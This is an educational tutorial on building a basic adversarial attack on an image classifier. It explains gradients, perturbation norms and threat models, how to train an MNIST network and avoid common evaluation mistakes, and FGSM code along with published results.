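# Building and Serving a Basic Adversarial Attack on an Image Classifier

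## What an adversarial attack on an image classifier is

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to a picture, usually a slight one, that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and the pixel-by-pixel difference between it and the original is called the perturbation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the usual illustration, in which a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but gives a different label to a second photograph that a person cannot tell from the first.

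An adversarial change to a picture does harm because of its direction, which the attacker has to compute. Random changes do less harm, even when they are much larger. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared the two on handwritten digits. Perturbations computed for a particular small network, with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy on them was still 51%.

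Most people who build such attacks want to test a model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that random testing reveals little about rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. An attack searches for the failure deliberately. Researchers also want to understand why a classifier that matches people on ordinary photographs can do no better than guessing under attack. A third use is privacy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass for somebody else. Both rely on the same technique, so the technique alone is not enough to judge whether a given use is legitimate.

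### From pixels to a loss

A computer normally stores a grayscale picture as a grid of whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour picture as three such grids, for red, green and blue. Neural-network software rescales these numbers. For example, the *ToTensor* function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, converts them to an array of values from 0.0 to 1.0, so 128 becomes 0.502. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 grayscale handwritten digits, becomes 784 numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, becomes 3,072.

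A classifier is a function that takes this array, x, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1, according to the documentation of PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss*. The class with the largest logit is the predicted label. Suppose a toy classifier distinguishes only "3", "8" and "5", and returns the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for a picture of a 3.

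Softmax converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. Here the three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. For the picture of a 3, it is −ln 0.659 = 0.42. If the correct class were "8", the same output would have a loss of −ln 0.242 = 1.42. The loss is low when the classifier puts most of its probability on the correct class. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, until the loss over many pictures is low.

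A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that somebody might adjust. The input gradient holds the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, with the weights fixed. Take one pixel of the toy picture, and suppose that brightening it lowers the logit for "3" at a rate of 1, raises the logit for "8" at a rate of 2 and leaves "5" alone. The slope of the loss for that pixel is

(0.659 − 1) × (−1) + 0.242 × 2 + 0.099 × 0 = 0.83

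so brightening the pixel by 0.01 should raise the loss by about 0.008. Recomputing the softmax confirms it: the loss goes from 0.417 to 0.425.

Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, can also compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel in one pass. *Adversarial Example Generation*, a PyTorch tutorial (Inkawhich, 2018), explains that training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while the attack uses backpropagation to adjust the image and raise the loss.

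An increase of 0.008 is small, but an image has many pixels, and their effects add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated the combined effect for a linear model, where a score is a weighted total of the pixels. If each of n pixels moves by ε in whichever direction helps the attack, and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the score moves by ε × m × n. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit with ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the score moves by 3.9, almost four times the gap between "3" and "8" in the toy example, although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed that they behave linearly enough for the same calculation to apply. Their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), fooled the networks they tried.

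### How small is small

A norm expresses the size of the whole perturbation, δ, as one number. Two norms matter most for images. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the perturbation's straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a four-pixel perturbation of (0.03, −0.01, 0.02, 0), the L∞ norm is 0.03 and the L2 norm is √0.0014, or about 0.037. The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest norm the perturbation may have.

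The usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which means that an attack may change each red, green or blue value by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses this budget, along with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an L∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

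An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps each, or change a single value by half its range. A perturbation that changes every value by the L∞ limit of 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, which exceeds the L2 budget. Results under one norm therefore can't replace results under the other.

Attacks on handwritten digits usually get a far larger budget. For MNIST it is 0.3 in the L∞ norm, or about 76 steps out of 255. Inkawhich, who ran budgets from 0 to 0.3, found that the noise starts to show at 0.15 and is obvious at 0.3, though people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a budget is fair because an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with a good deal of gray in between. Budgets above 0.5 are too large, because an attacker can then turn any picture uniformly gray, which a person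 couldn't read either, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

The same budget number can allow different amounts of change on different pixel scales. Mądry and colleagues write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8 because they count in stored levels. The panda picture in Goodfellow's paper has ε = 0.007, which would be nearly two levels on a 0-to-1 scale. According to the paper, though, it corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the attacked network converts pixels to real numbers. Anyone who reports a budget should also give the norm and the pixel range.

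Researchers disagree about whether these budgets are the right ones. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the 8/255 setting in RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant models, is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors pick out the altered images almost perfectly. This objection matters mainly for systems that screen their inputs. Carlini and colleagues worry instead that real attackers have no reason to respect a norm at all, but they still defend norms as a precise minimum test. They argue that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though passing does not prove that it can resist them.

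### Two ways to state the attack

With a loss and a norm in hand, the attack becomes an optimisation problem. It comes in two forms, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack implementations, call FixedBudget and MinNorm. Write f for the classifier, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The fixed-budget attack does as much damage as it can within the allowance:

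maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the label of x + δ being different from y and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The condition on the pixel range appears in both because an array with a value of 1.2 in it is not a picture.

The two forms go back to two groups who arrived at gradient-based attacks independently in 2013, with different aims. One group came from computer security. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the problem to work on spam filters in 2004, which showed that a few well-chosen words could get a message past a linear filter. Many people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. An early test on malicious PDF files seemed to support them, but it used an attack suited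 to linear classifiers, which succeeded on only 0.025% of the samples even at its most aggressive. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013, describes an attack that instead follows the classifier's gradient, within a maximum distance from the original sample. This attack evaded both support vector machines (a family of classifiers older than deep learning) and neural networks. The paper also shows an altered handwritten "3" that a linear classifier took for a "7".

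Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, not to break them, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would switch its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, though they had expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. They named the altered images "adversarial examples", which is still the standard term.

Which form to use depends on the question. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as small as possible. They argue that the smallest change shows how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker who can make a larger change will use it to make the wrong answer as confident as possible, so a security test should do the same. That seems right for security, though the two forms are more closely related than the argument suggests. If a tester finds the smallest successful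 change for every test image, the share of images where it is no larger than ε is the attack's success rate at budget ε, and the remaining share is the robust accuracy. Cinà and colleagues note that the median of those smallest changes is the budget at which half the attacks succeed.

Solving either problem exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues used an approximation in which they added the size of the perturbation to the loss for the label they wanted, then searched for a balance between the two at which the label flipped. All practical attacks are approximations of this kind. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

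### What the attacker wants and knows

A budget limits how much the attacker may change the image. A full description of the attack, which security researchers call a threat model, also covers the attacker's goal and knowledge.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label, t. In the fixed-budget form, a targeted attacker minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead of maximising the loss on the correct label. Szegedy's group, for example, altered unrelated photographs so that AlexNet labelled every one of them an ostrich. Targeted attacks are generally harder because only one wrong label counts as success. In the security literature, Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for an attack on particular samples or users, and "error-specific" for an attack that aims at a chosen label.

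Testers also have to decide which pictures count. Many papers count an altered picture as a success only if the model classified the original correctly, and Inkawhich's code skips any digit the model already gets wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that other papers accept any change of label.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, which may be a full list of probabilities or just the winning label. Vassilev and colleagues add a gray-box range in between, which includes an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker usually knows something about the system; for example, anyone who sends pictures to an animal classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training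 data contained animals.

Vassilev and colleagues explain that white-box attacks test a model against the worst case, which is the reason to begin with them. Outsiders seldom have white-box access, but people testing their own classifier already have its weights. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender should assume that the attacker knows how the system works, because such knowledge tends not to stay secret. A model that truly withstands an attacker who has its weights will also withstand one who does not, but the reverse does not hold.

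## Building and training the classifier

The easiest way to get a model for practicing a white-box attack is to train one. Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial attacks a small convolutional network that sorts MNIST digits into ten classes. The network has about 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and an ordinary computer can train it without a graphics card.

### The network, layer by layer

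A convolution slides a small grid of weights, or filter, across the image and records a weighted sum at each position. The first layer has 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels. Each fits into 26 positions along a row of 28 pixels, so it turns the 28 × 28 digit into a 26 × 26 map. ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero. Without a step like this, the stacked layers would be equivalent to a single linear function. The second convolution has 64 filters, each spanning all 32 maps, and reduces the map size to 24 × 24.

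Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width to 12. Flattening the 64 maps into one row gives 64 × 12 × 12 = 9,216 features. A fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, reduces these to 128, and another reduces the 128 to ten logits. Dropout sets a random share of the values to zero during training so the network doesn't depend on a few of them. Here it zeroes a quarter of the values after pooling and half of the 128.

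| Layer | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 × 28 × 28 | 0 |
| Convolution, 32 filters, then ReLU | 32 × 26 × 26 | 320 |
| Convolution, 64 filters, then ReLU | 64 × 24 × 24 | 18,496 |
| Max pooling, then dropout (0.25) | 64 × 12 × 12 | 0 |
| Flattening | 9,216 | 0 |
| Fully connected, then ReLU and dropout (0.5) | 128 | 1,179,776 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 1,290 |
| Total | | 1,199,882 |

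Each of the 32 filters in the first layer has nine weights and one added constant, for a total of 320 parameters. Each of the 64 filters in the second layer has 3 × 3 × 32 weights and a constant, or 289 parameters. The first fully connected layer has 9,216 × 128 weights and 128 constants, which make up 98% of the network's parameters.

The parameter count is also a quick check that the right network is in memory. The University of Toronto course notebook *Adversarial Examples* is meant to show that one attack works on both a fully connected network and a convolutional one. But the line that should create the convolutional network creates a second fully connected one, so the notebook attacks the same design twice. Printing the count would have exposed the mistake, because the fully connected network has 40,480 parameters and the convolutional one has 17,432.

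### One training step, and the loop around it

The tutorial comes with trained weights, but the training script is short. CMS ML's *Pytorch mnist*, a copy of the script kept by particle physicists at CERN, has this loop at its core, slightly condensed here:

```python
net.train()
for digits, labels in train_loader:
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = F.nll_loss(net(digits), labels)
    loss.backward()
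    optimizer.step()
```

Each pass through the loop handles a batch of 64 digits. The network returns the logarithm of each class's probability, from which *nll_loss* computes the average cross-entropy loss over the batch. Then *backward* computes the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 1,199,882 parameters, and *step* moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version of this update, with a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.200 with a slope of 0.5 would become 0.195. The script uses Adadelta, a variant that adapts the step for each weight to its recent slopes. The call to *zero_grad* clears the old slopes, because PyTorch otherwise adds the new ones to them.

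MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so one pass over them (an epoch) takes 938 steps, the last on a half-size batch. The script runs 14 epochs, or 13,132 steps. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and drops by 30% after each epoch, ending at about 0.01.

A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. If the loss stays there, the network isn't learning. On MNIST, the loss should drop fast. A similar network by PyImageSearch, a computer-vision tutorial site, had an average loss of 0.19 over its first epoch.

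After each epoch, the script measures accuracy on 10,000 digits not used in training, because a network can memorise its training pictures. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a CIFAR-10 network reached 98% accuracy on its training pictures but only 80% on others. Inkawhich's network labels 98.73% of the held-out digits correctly, which is ordinary for a small network. PyImageSearch's gets 98.77%, and the MNIST network in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gets 99.3%.

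Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report this clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without an attack, in every evaluation. It provides a baseline for the later results and reveals several of the set-up mistakes below.

### Colour photographs and pretrained networks

CIFAR-10 needs few changes to the recipe. The first convolution takes three input channels instead of one, so it has 896 parameters. The images are 32 pixels wide, so the feature maps shrink from 32 to 30 to 28 and pool to 14, which gives 64 × 14 × 14 = 12,544 features. The first fully connected layer must accept that many inputs, or PyTorch raises a shape error.

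The harder part is getting high accuracy. PyTorch's *Training a Classifier* (2017) trains a network of 62,006 parameters on CIFAR-10 for two epochs and reaches 54% accuracy, with 71% on ships but only 30% on cats. That is fine for learning the steps, but the network misclassifies nearly half the test pictures before an attack begins. A ResNet, a deeper network with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, is a more useful target. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses a wide ResNet with 95% accuracy.

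CIFAR-10 is the natural choice for comparing a result with published ones. For example, *Auto-ART* (2026) tests its evaluation software on ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench ranking, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The models' listed robust accuracies range from 43.21% to 70.69%.

Almost nobody testing an attack on ImageNet needs to train a network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* trains its own models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but uses a pretrained one for ImageNet. The smallest common option is ResNet-18. According to PyTorch's *resnet18* documentation, it has 11,689,512 parameters in a 44.7 MB file and assigns the correct label, out of 1,000 classes, to 69.758% of ImageNet test photographs. Its standard preparation resizes a photograph to 256 pixels, crops it to the central 224 × 224, and normalises the values. The attack normally works on that crop,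 which has 150,528 values, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit.

A pretrained ResNet is the better choice for questions about ordinary photographs, or when the system under test builds on such a network. Results on tiny images don't settle those questions, because some defences that work on low-resolution images fail on high-resolution ones, as *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) points out. When a defence claims to work on both MNIST and another dataset, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tests it only on the larger one. MNIST is still the best dataset for debugging an attack, since a full run takes minutes and mistakes are easy to see.

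### Normalisation belongs inside the model

The training script's data loader takes pixel values between 0 and 1, subtracts 0.1307, the MNIST average, and divides by 0.3081, the standard deviation. Black goes from 0 to −0.42 and white from 1 to 2.82. This helps training, but it changes the units of the perturbation budget.

If a tester applies a budget of 0.3 to the normalised digits, the attack can change each value by only 0.3 × 0.3081 = 0.092 on the original pixel scale. That is less than a third of the budget the tester reports, so the model looks much more robust than it is. Inkawhich's one-step attack leaves accuracy at 91% with a budget of 0.1 and at 17% with 0.3.

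*Adversarial Attack Demo*, a public web demo that attacks ResNet-18, mistakenly adds ε to the normalised photograph in its one-step attack, although the code comment describes a change in pixel space. The default budget of 0.03 should allow a change of more than seven of the 255 brightness steps, but it allows fewer than two because normalisation divides pixel values by ImageNet's standard deviations, which are 0.224 to 0.229. The demo prints the measured L∞ norm beside the budget, so an attentive user could notice the mistake.

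Clipping can cause the opposite error. An attack normally clips values to the range 0 to 1. On normalised digits, this turns the black background into 13% gray and full white into 44% gray, even with a budget of zero. Full-white pixels therefore change by 0.56, and the attack's measured success includes errors caused by clipping.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) calls the handling of normalisation a "crucial implementation detail". Its attacks convert each image back to raw pixels, apply the budget and the pixel limits, and then normalise the result again. Inkawhich's current code does the same. An earlier version of Inkawhich's tutorial skipped normalisation, although the script that trained the network applied it. The budget was therefore in the right units, but the network received digits with much less contrast than those it had trained on.

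The tidier solution is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, as Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, a paper on a library of ready-made attacks, recommends:

```python
class PixelModel(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, net, mean, std):
        super().__init__()
        self.net = net
        self.register_buffer("mean", torch.tensor(mean).view(1, -1, 1, 1))
        self.register_buffer("std", torch.tensor(std).view(1, -1, 1, 1))

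    def forward(self, pixels):
        return self.net((pixels - self.mean) / self.std)

model = PixelModel(net, [0.1307], [0.3081]).eval()
```

Any attack can now treat the model as a function of pixels from 0 to 1. Backpropagation passes through the new normalisation layer, so the input gradient is in pixel units too. The change of units doesn't affect a one-step L∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's sign, because dividing by a positive number leaves the sign unchanged. It does affect an L2 attack on colour pictures, because dividing each channel by its own standard deviation changes the gradient's direction. The tester also has to remove normalisation from the data loader, or it happens twice and a full-white pixel reaches the network as 8.73.

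The attacked model should include every preprocessing step. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) tested a classifier that normalises each signal and pads it to a fixed length. Leaving out those steps and using a cruder description of the noise lowered measured robust accuracy by about 70 percentage points. The comparison changed both things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the missing steps.

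### Evaluation mode

Dropout should be on during training and off otherwise. In PyTorch, *train()* turns it on and *eval()* turns it off. A new model starts in training mode, and loading weights doesn't change that, so the tester has to call *eval()* before the attack.

With dropout on, each run uses a different random part of the network, so the same digit can get different labels on two runs. If dropout changes the label after an attack, the tester will wrongly count the attack as a success. A perturbation that would otherwise have worked may also fail, because the attack computes its gradient on one random part of the network and the tester checks the result on another.

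Standard tools don't reliably detect random behaviour in a model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that AutoAttack can fail against models with random behaviour and gives only a warning that is easy to miss. A simple check is to run one picture through the model twice and compare the logits, which should match.

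ResNets also need evaluation mode because they use batch normalisation, which in training mode rescales values according to the other pictures in the batch. The label for one picture can therefore depend on the others, and every run updates the stored averages, so testing changes the model. *Training a Classifier* never calls *eval()*, which does no harm because its network has neither dropout nor batch normalisation. Anyone who reuses its test loop for a network with either has to add the call.

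Test loops often use both evaluation mode and `no_grad()`, but only `no_grad()` turns gradients off. An attack needs gradients, so it runs the model in evaluation mode without `no_grad()`.

### Labels and the last softmax

PyTorch numbers classes from 0. MNIST labels are hard to get wrong because the digit 3 is class 3. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, the test labels have to match ImageNet's numbering, which begins with tench (0), goldfish (1) and great white shark (2). *ImageFolder*, PyTorch's usual loader for folders of photographs, numbers the folders it finds in alphabetical order. If a test set contains only goldfish and sharks, *ImageFolder* labels goldfish as class 0, which the pretrained network uses for tench.

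If the classes are numbered wrongly, nearly every prediction counts as an error before the attack begins. The success rate then comes out close to 100% if the tester counts any label other than the supposedly correct one as a success. The attack also pushes photographs of goldfish away from "tench" instead of "goldfish". Accuracy near zero on the unaltered photographs is a sign of this mistake. *Adversarial Attack Demo* avoids the numbering problem by treating the network's top prediction as the correct label, but then an attack that corrects a misclassified photograph also counts as a success.

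Training a network that ends in a softmax with PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* applies softmax twice, because the loss expects logits and applies softmax itself. The second softmax doesn't change the order of the classes, so the mistake doesn't show up in clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network and PyTorch's pretrained models return logits, so they work with *CrossEntropyLoss*. PyImageSearch's network ends in a softmax, but it uses a loss that expects probabilities, so that pairing also works.

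In training, the extra softmax makes the loss stop falling too early. Even if the network gives the correct digit a probability of 1, the second softmax reduces it to e/(e + 9) = 0.23, for a loss of 1.46. During an attack, the extra softmax shrinks the gradient. In a targeted attack on a confident network, the slope of the loss with respect to the target's logit should be close to −1. The extra softmax multiplies that slope by roughly the target's probability, so if the probability is one in a million, the slope is about a millionth of what it should be. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient can still work until the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. The attack then leaves the pixels unchanged, and the tester wrongly records the model as robust.

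Inkawhich's network ends in log-softmax, which is safe because applying softmax to log-probabilities returns the same probabilities. A tester who is unsure whether a network outputs probabilities can print one output. If its ten values are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, they are probabilities, and the tester should remove the softmax that produced them before the attack.

Gradients can vanish even with a single softmax if the logits are very large. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients* demonstrates this on three MNIST digits with a network trained to produce such logits. A 200-step attack on the cross-entropy loss gave a robust accuracy of 100%, while the same attack on the differences between logits gave 0%. Three digits are too few to estimate robust accuracy reliably, but the second result shows that the first was false. Printing the input gradient for a few images before choosing a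 budget can reveal this problem. In *Zero gradients when trying to implement FGSM*, a post on PyTorch's forum, a beginner printed the gradient and found only zeros, which increasing ε could not fix.

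## Attacking with one gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once, then moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture of a panda to attack GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the network classified the original as a panda with 58% confidence and the altered copy as a gibbon with 99% confidence. The attack only pushed the picture away from "panda", without aiming for "gibbon".

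### The best step for each norm

FGSM is an approximate solution to the fixed-budget attack. Close to the original picture, the loss is nearly a straight-line function of the pixels, so a first-order Taylor expansion describes it well:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g is the input gradient and n is the number of pixel values. The attacker can't change L(x), so they try to make the sum as large as possible.

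An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can treat each term on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is largest at δᵢ = −ε. The best step is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. A pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because moving it uses up none of the other pixels' allowance.

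Under an L2 budget, all the pixels draw on one allowance, and the attacker should spend more of it where the slope is steep. The sum equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when the two point the same way, so the best step is

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

and the loss rises by about ε‖g‖₂. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, express both results as one rule: the gain is ε times the gradient's size in the "dual" norm. The dual of L∞ is L1, the sum of absolute values, and L2 is its own dual.

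The L2 version has several names. The attack library CleverHans uses "Fast Gradient Method" for the whole family, while *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, uses "Fast Gradient L2". The raw gradient can be long for one picture and almost zero for the next. Dividing by ‖g‖₂ keeps the altered picture exactly ε from the original, according to AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*.

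### Four pixels by hand

Suppose a linear classifier for four-pixel pictures multiplies the pixels by the weights (1, −2, 3, −1), adds 0.5, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For the pixels (0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8), the score is

0.2 − 1.2 + 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.2

so the answer is "cat". The loss for "cat" rises as the score falls, so the attack lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. With ε = 0.05, the score falls by 0.05 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 1) = 0.35, to −0.15, and the answer becomes "dog".

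The sign step has an L2 length of 0.05 × √4 = 0.1. The table compares it with the best L2 step of the same length.

| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Sign step | L2 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.026 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.052 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.077 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.8 | +0.05 | +0.026 |
| Score | | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.19 |

The L2 step lowers the score further but exceeds the L∞ budget on the second and third pixels. Shrinking the step until no pixel moves by more than 0.05 leaves a score of −0.05, which is worse for the attacker than the sign step's score.

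If a coin flip determines whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.05, the average shift in the score is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.05 × √(1 + 4 + 9 + 1), or about 0.19. Only three of the 16 possible sign patterns change the answer to "dog".

The gap between the attack and random noise widens as the number of pixels grows. If n weights have equal size, the attack's shift grows in proportion to n, while the typical random shift grows in proportion to √n. The attack is then 28 times as strong as noise of the same size on a 784-pixel digit, and 388 times as strong on an ImageNet crop.

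For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step is exactly optimal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, with an error rate of 1.6%. A sign step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. The perturbation was the same pattern of plus and minus signs for every 3 and the reverse for every 7, but a person would not connect the pattern with either digit.

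### The attack in code

The function below expects a model that includes its own normalisation, returns logits and is in evaluation mode.

```python
def fgsm(model, x, y, eps, target=None):
    x = x.clone().detach().requires_grad_(True)    # 1
    logits = model(x)                              # 2
    labels = y if target is None else target
    loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, labels)         # 3
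    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)           # 4
    way = 1 if target is None else -1
    x_adv = x + way * eps * grad.sign()            # 5
    return x_adv.clamp(0, 1).detach()              # 6
```

1. Copy the pictures and turn on gradient tracking for the copy. PyTorch tracks the weights by default, but not the inputs.
2. Run the model to get the logits.
3. Compute the loss, using the correct labels for an untargeted attack or the labels the attacker wants for a targeted one.
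4. Get the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The weights don't change.
5. Move every pixel value by ε. The untargeted attack adds the sign of the gradient to raise the loss on the correct label. The targeted attack subtracts it to lower the loss on the target label.
6. Clip the values to the range 0 to 1 and return the result.

For the L2 attack, two lines replace step 5:

```python
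    norm = grad.flatten(1).norm(dim=1).clamp_min(1e-12)
    x_adv = x + way * eps * grad / norm.view(-1, 1, 1, 1)
```

The code computes a separate norm for each picture. If it used one norm for a batch of 64 pictures with equally long gradients, each picture would get only an eighth of its budget.

After clipping, the L∞ step is still optimal for the linear approximation of the loss, because each pixel moves as far in the right direction as the budget and the pixel range allow. Clipping does weaken the L2 attack. If the step would push a black or white pixel out of range, clipping removes that change without increasing the change to other pixels, so part of the L2 budget goes unused. The unused portion can be considerable on MNIST, where most pixels are black.

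*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the targeted version to Kurakin and colleagues, who published it in 2016. Besides the sign, it differs from the untargeted attack in how it changes the logits. The untargeted gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the runner-up's rises most. If the model is confident, the targeted gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises the target's, however unlikely the target is.

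Some target classes are much harder to reach than others. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one gradient step toward a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The step always worked for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes.

A common bug is to change the label without changing the sign in step 5, which moves the picture away from the target. To catch it, a tester can compute the loss before and after the step. The loss should usually rise in an untargeted attack and fall in a targeted one.

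Captum, a PyTorch library for analysing models, has a ready-made FGSM function that doesn't clip pixel values unless the user sets limits. Its default loss takes the logarithm of the model's outputs, so a model that returns logits needs a different loss. The function also leaves a pixel unchanged if the slope there is smaller than one millionth. If the model is very confident, every slope can be that small, and the function then returns the original picture, even though the signs of the slopes might have been good enough for an attack.

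### Normalisation and the two steps

Normalisation leaves the sign step unchanged, but it can change the direction of an L2 step on colour images, because that step depends on the relative sizes of the gradient's components as well as their signs.

Suppose two channels have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, and the loss has the same slope per unit of raw pixel value in both. An L2 attack should change both equally. If the attack runs on normalised values, it multiplies each slope by the channel's standard deviation. Converting the step back to raw pixels multiplies by the standard deviation again, so the second channel changes nine times as much as the first. For the same raw L2 length, this step achieves 78% of the possible increase in the loss.

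The usual ImageNet standard deviations range only from 0.224 to 0.229, so normalising with them changes the step's direction by at most 1.3 degrees. The change in the step's length is a bigger problem, because an L2 budget of 0.5 on normalised values is only about 0.11 on raw pixels. Grayscale digits have one channel, so normalisation can't change the step's direction.

### How much one step achieves

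Inkawhich ran the untargeted attack on all 10,000 MNIST test digits at seven budgets. The last column gives the attack's success rate on the 9,873 digits that the network classified correctly beforehand.

| ε | Still correct | Accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,873 | 98.7% | – |
| 0.05 | 9,630 | 96.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 9,059 | 90.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.15 | 7,793 | 77.9% | 21.1% |
| 0.2 | 5,579 | 55.8% | 43.5% |
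| 0.25 | 3,254 | 32.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,654 | 16.5% | 83.2% |

The tutorial says that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing between ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.3. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so 16.5% is still above it. The tutorial also describes a drop of about 4% at ε = 0.05, where the printed figures show 2.4 points. Both remarks are probably left over from the earlier version of the code, which gave the network digits without normalisation. An attack that deliberately avoids the correct label can push accuracy below random guessing, even to zero.

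The same attack succeeds more often on some models than on others, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the model. At ε = 0.25, Inkawhich's network gets 67.5% of the digits wrong. At the same ε, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

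A bigger budget doesn't always raise the error rate much. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites FGSM error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. This is probably because the gradient is accurate only near the original picture, and a long step goes beyond that region.

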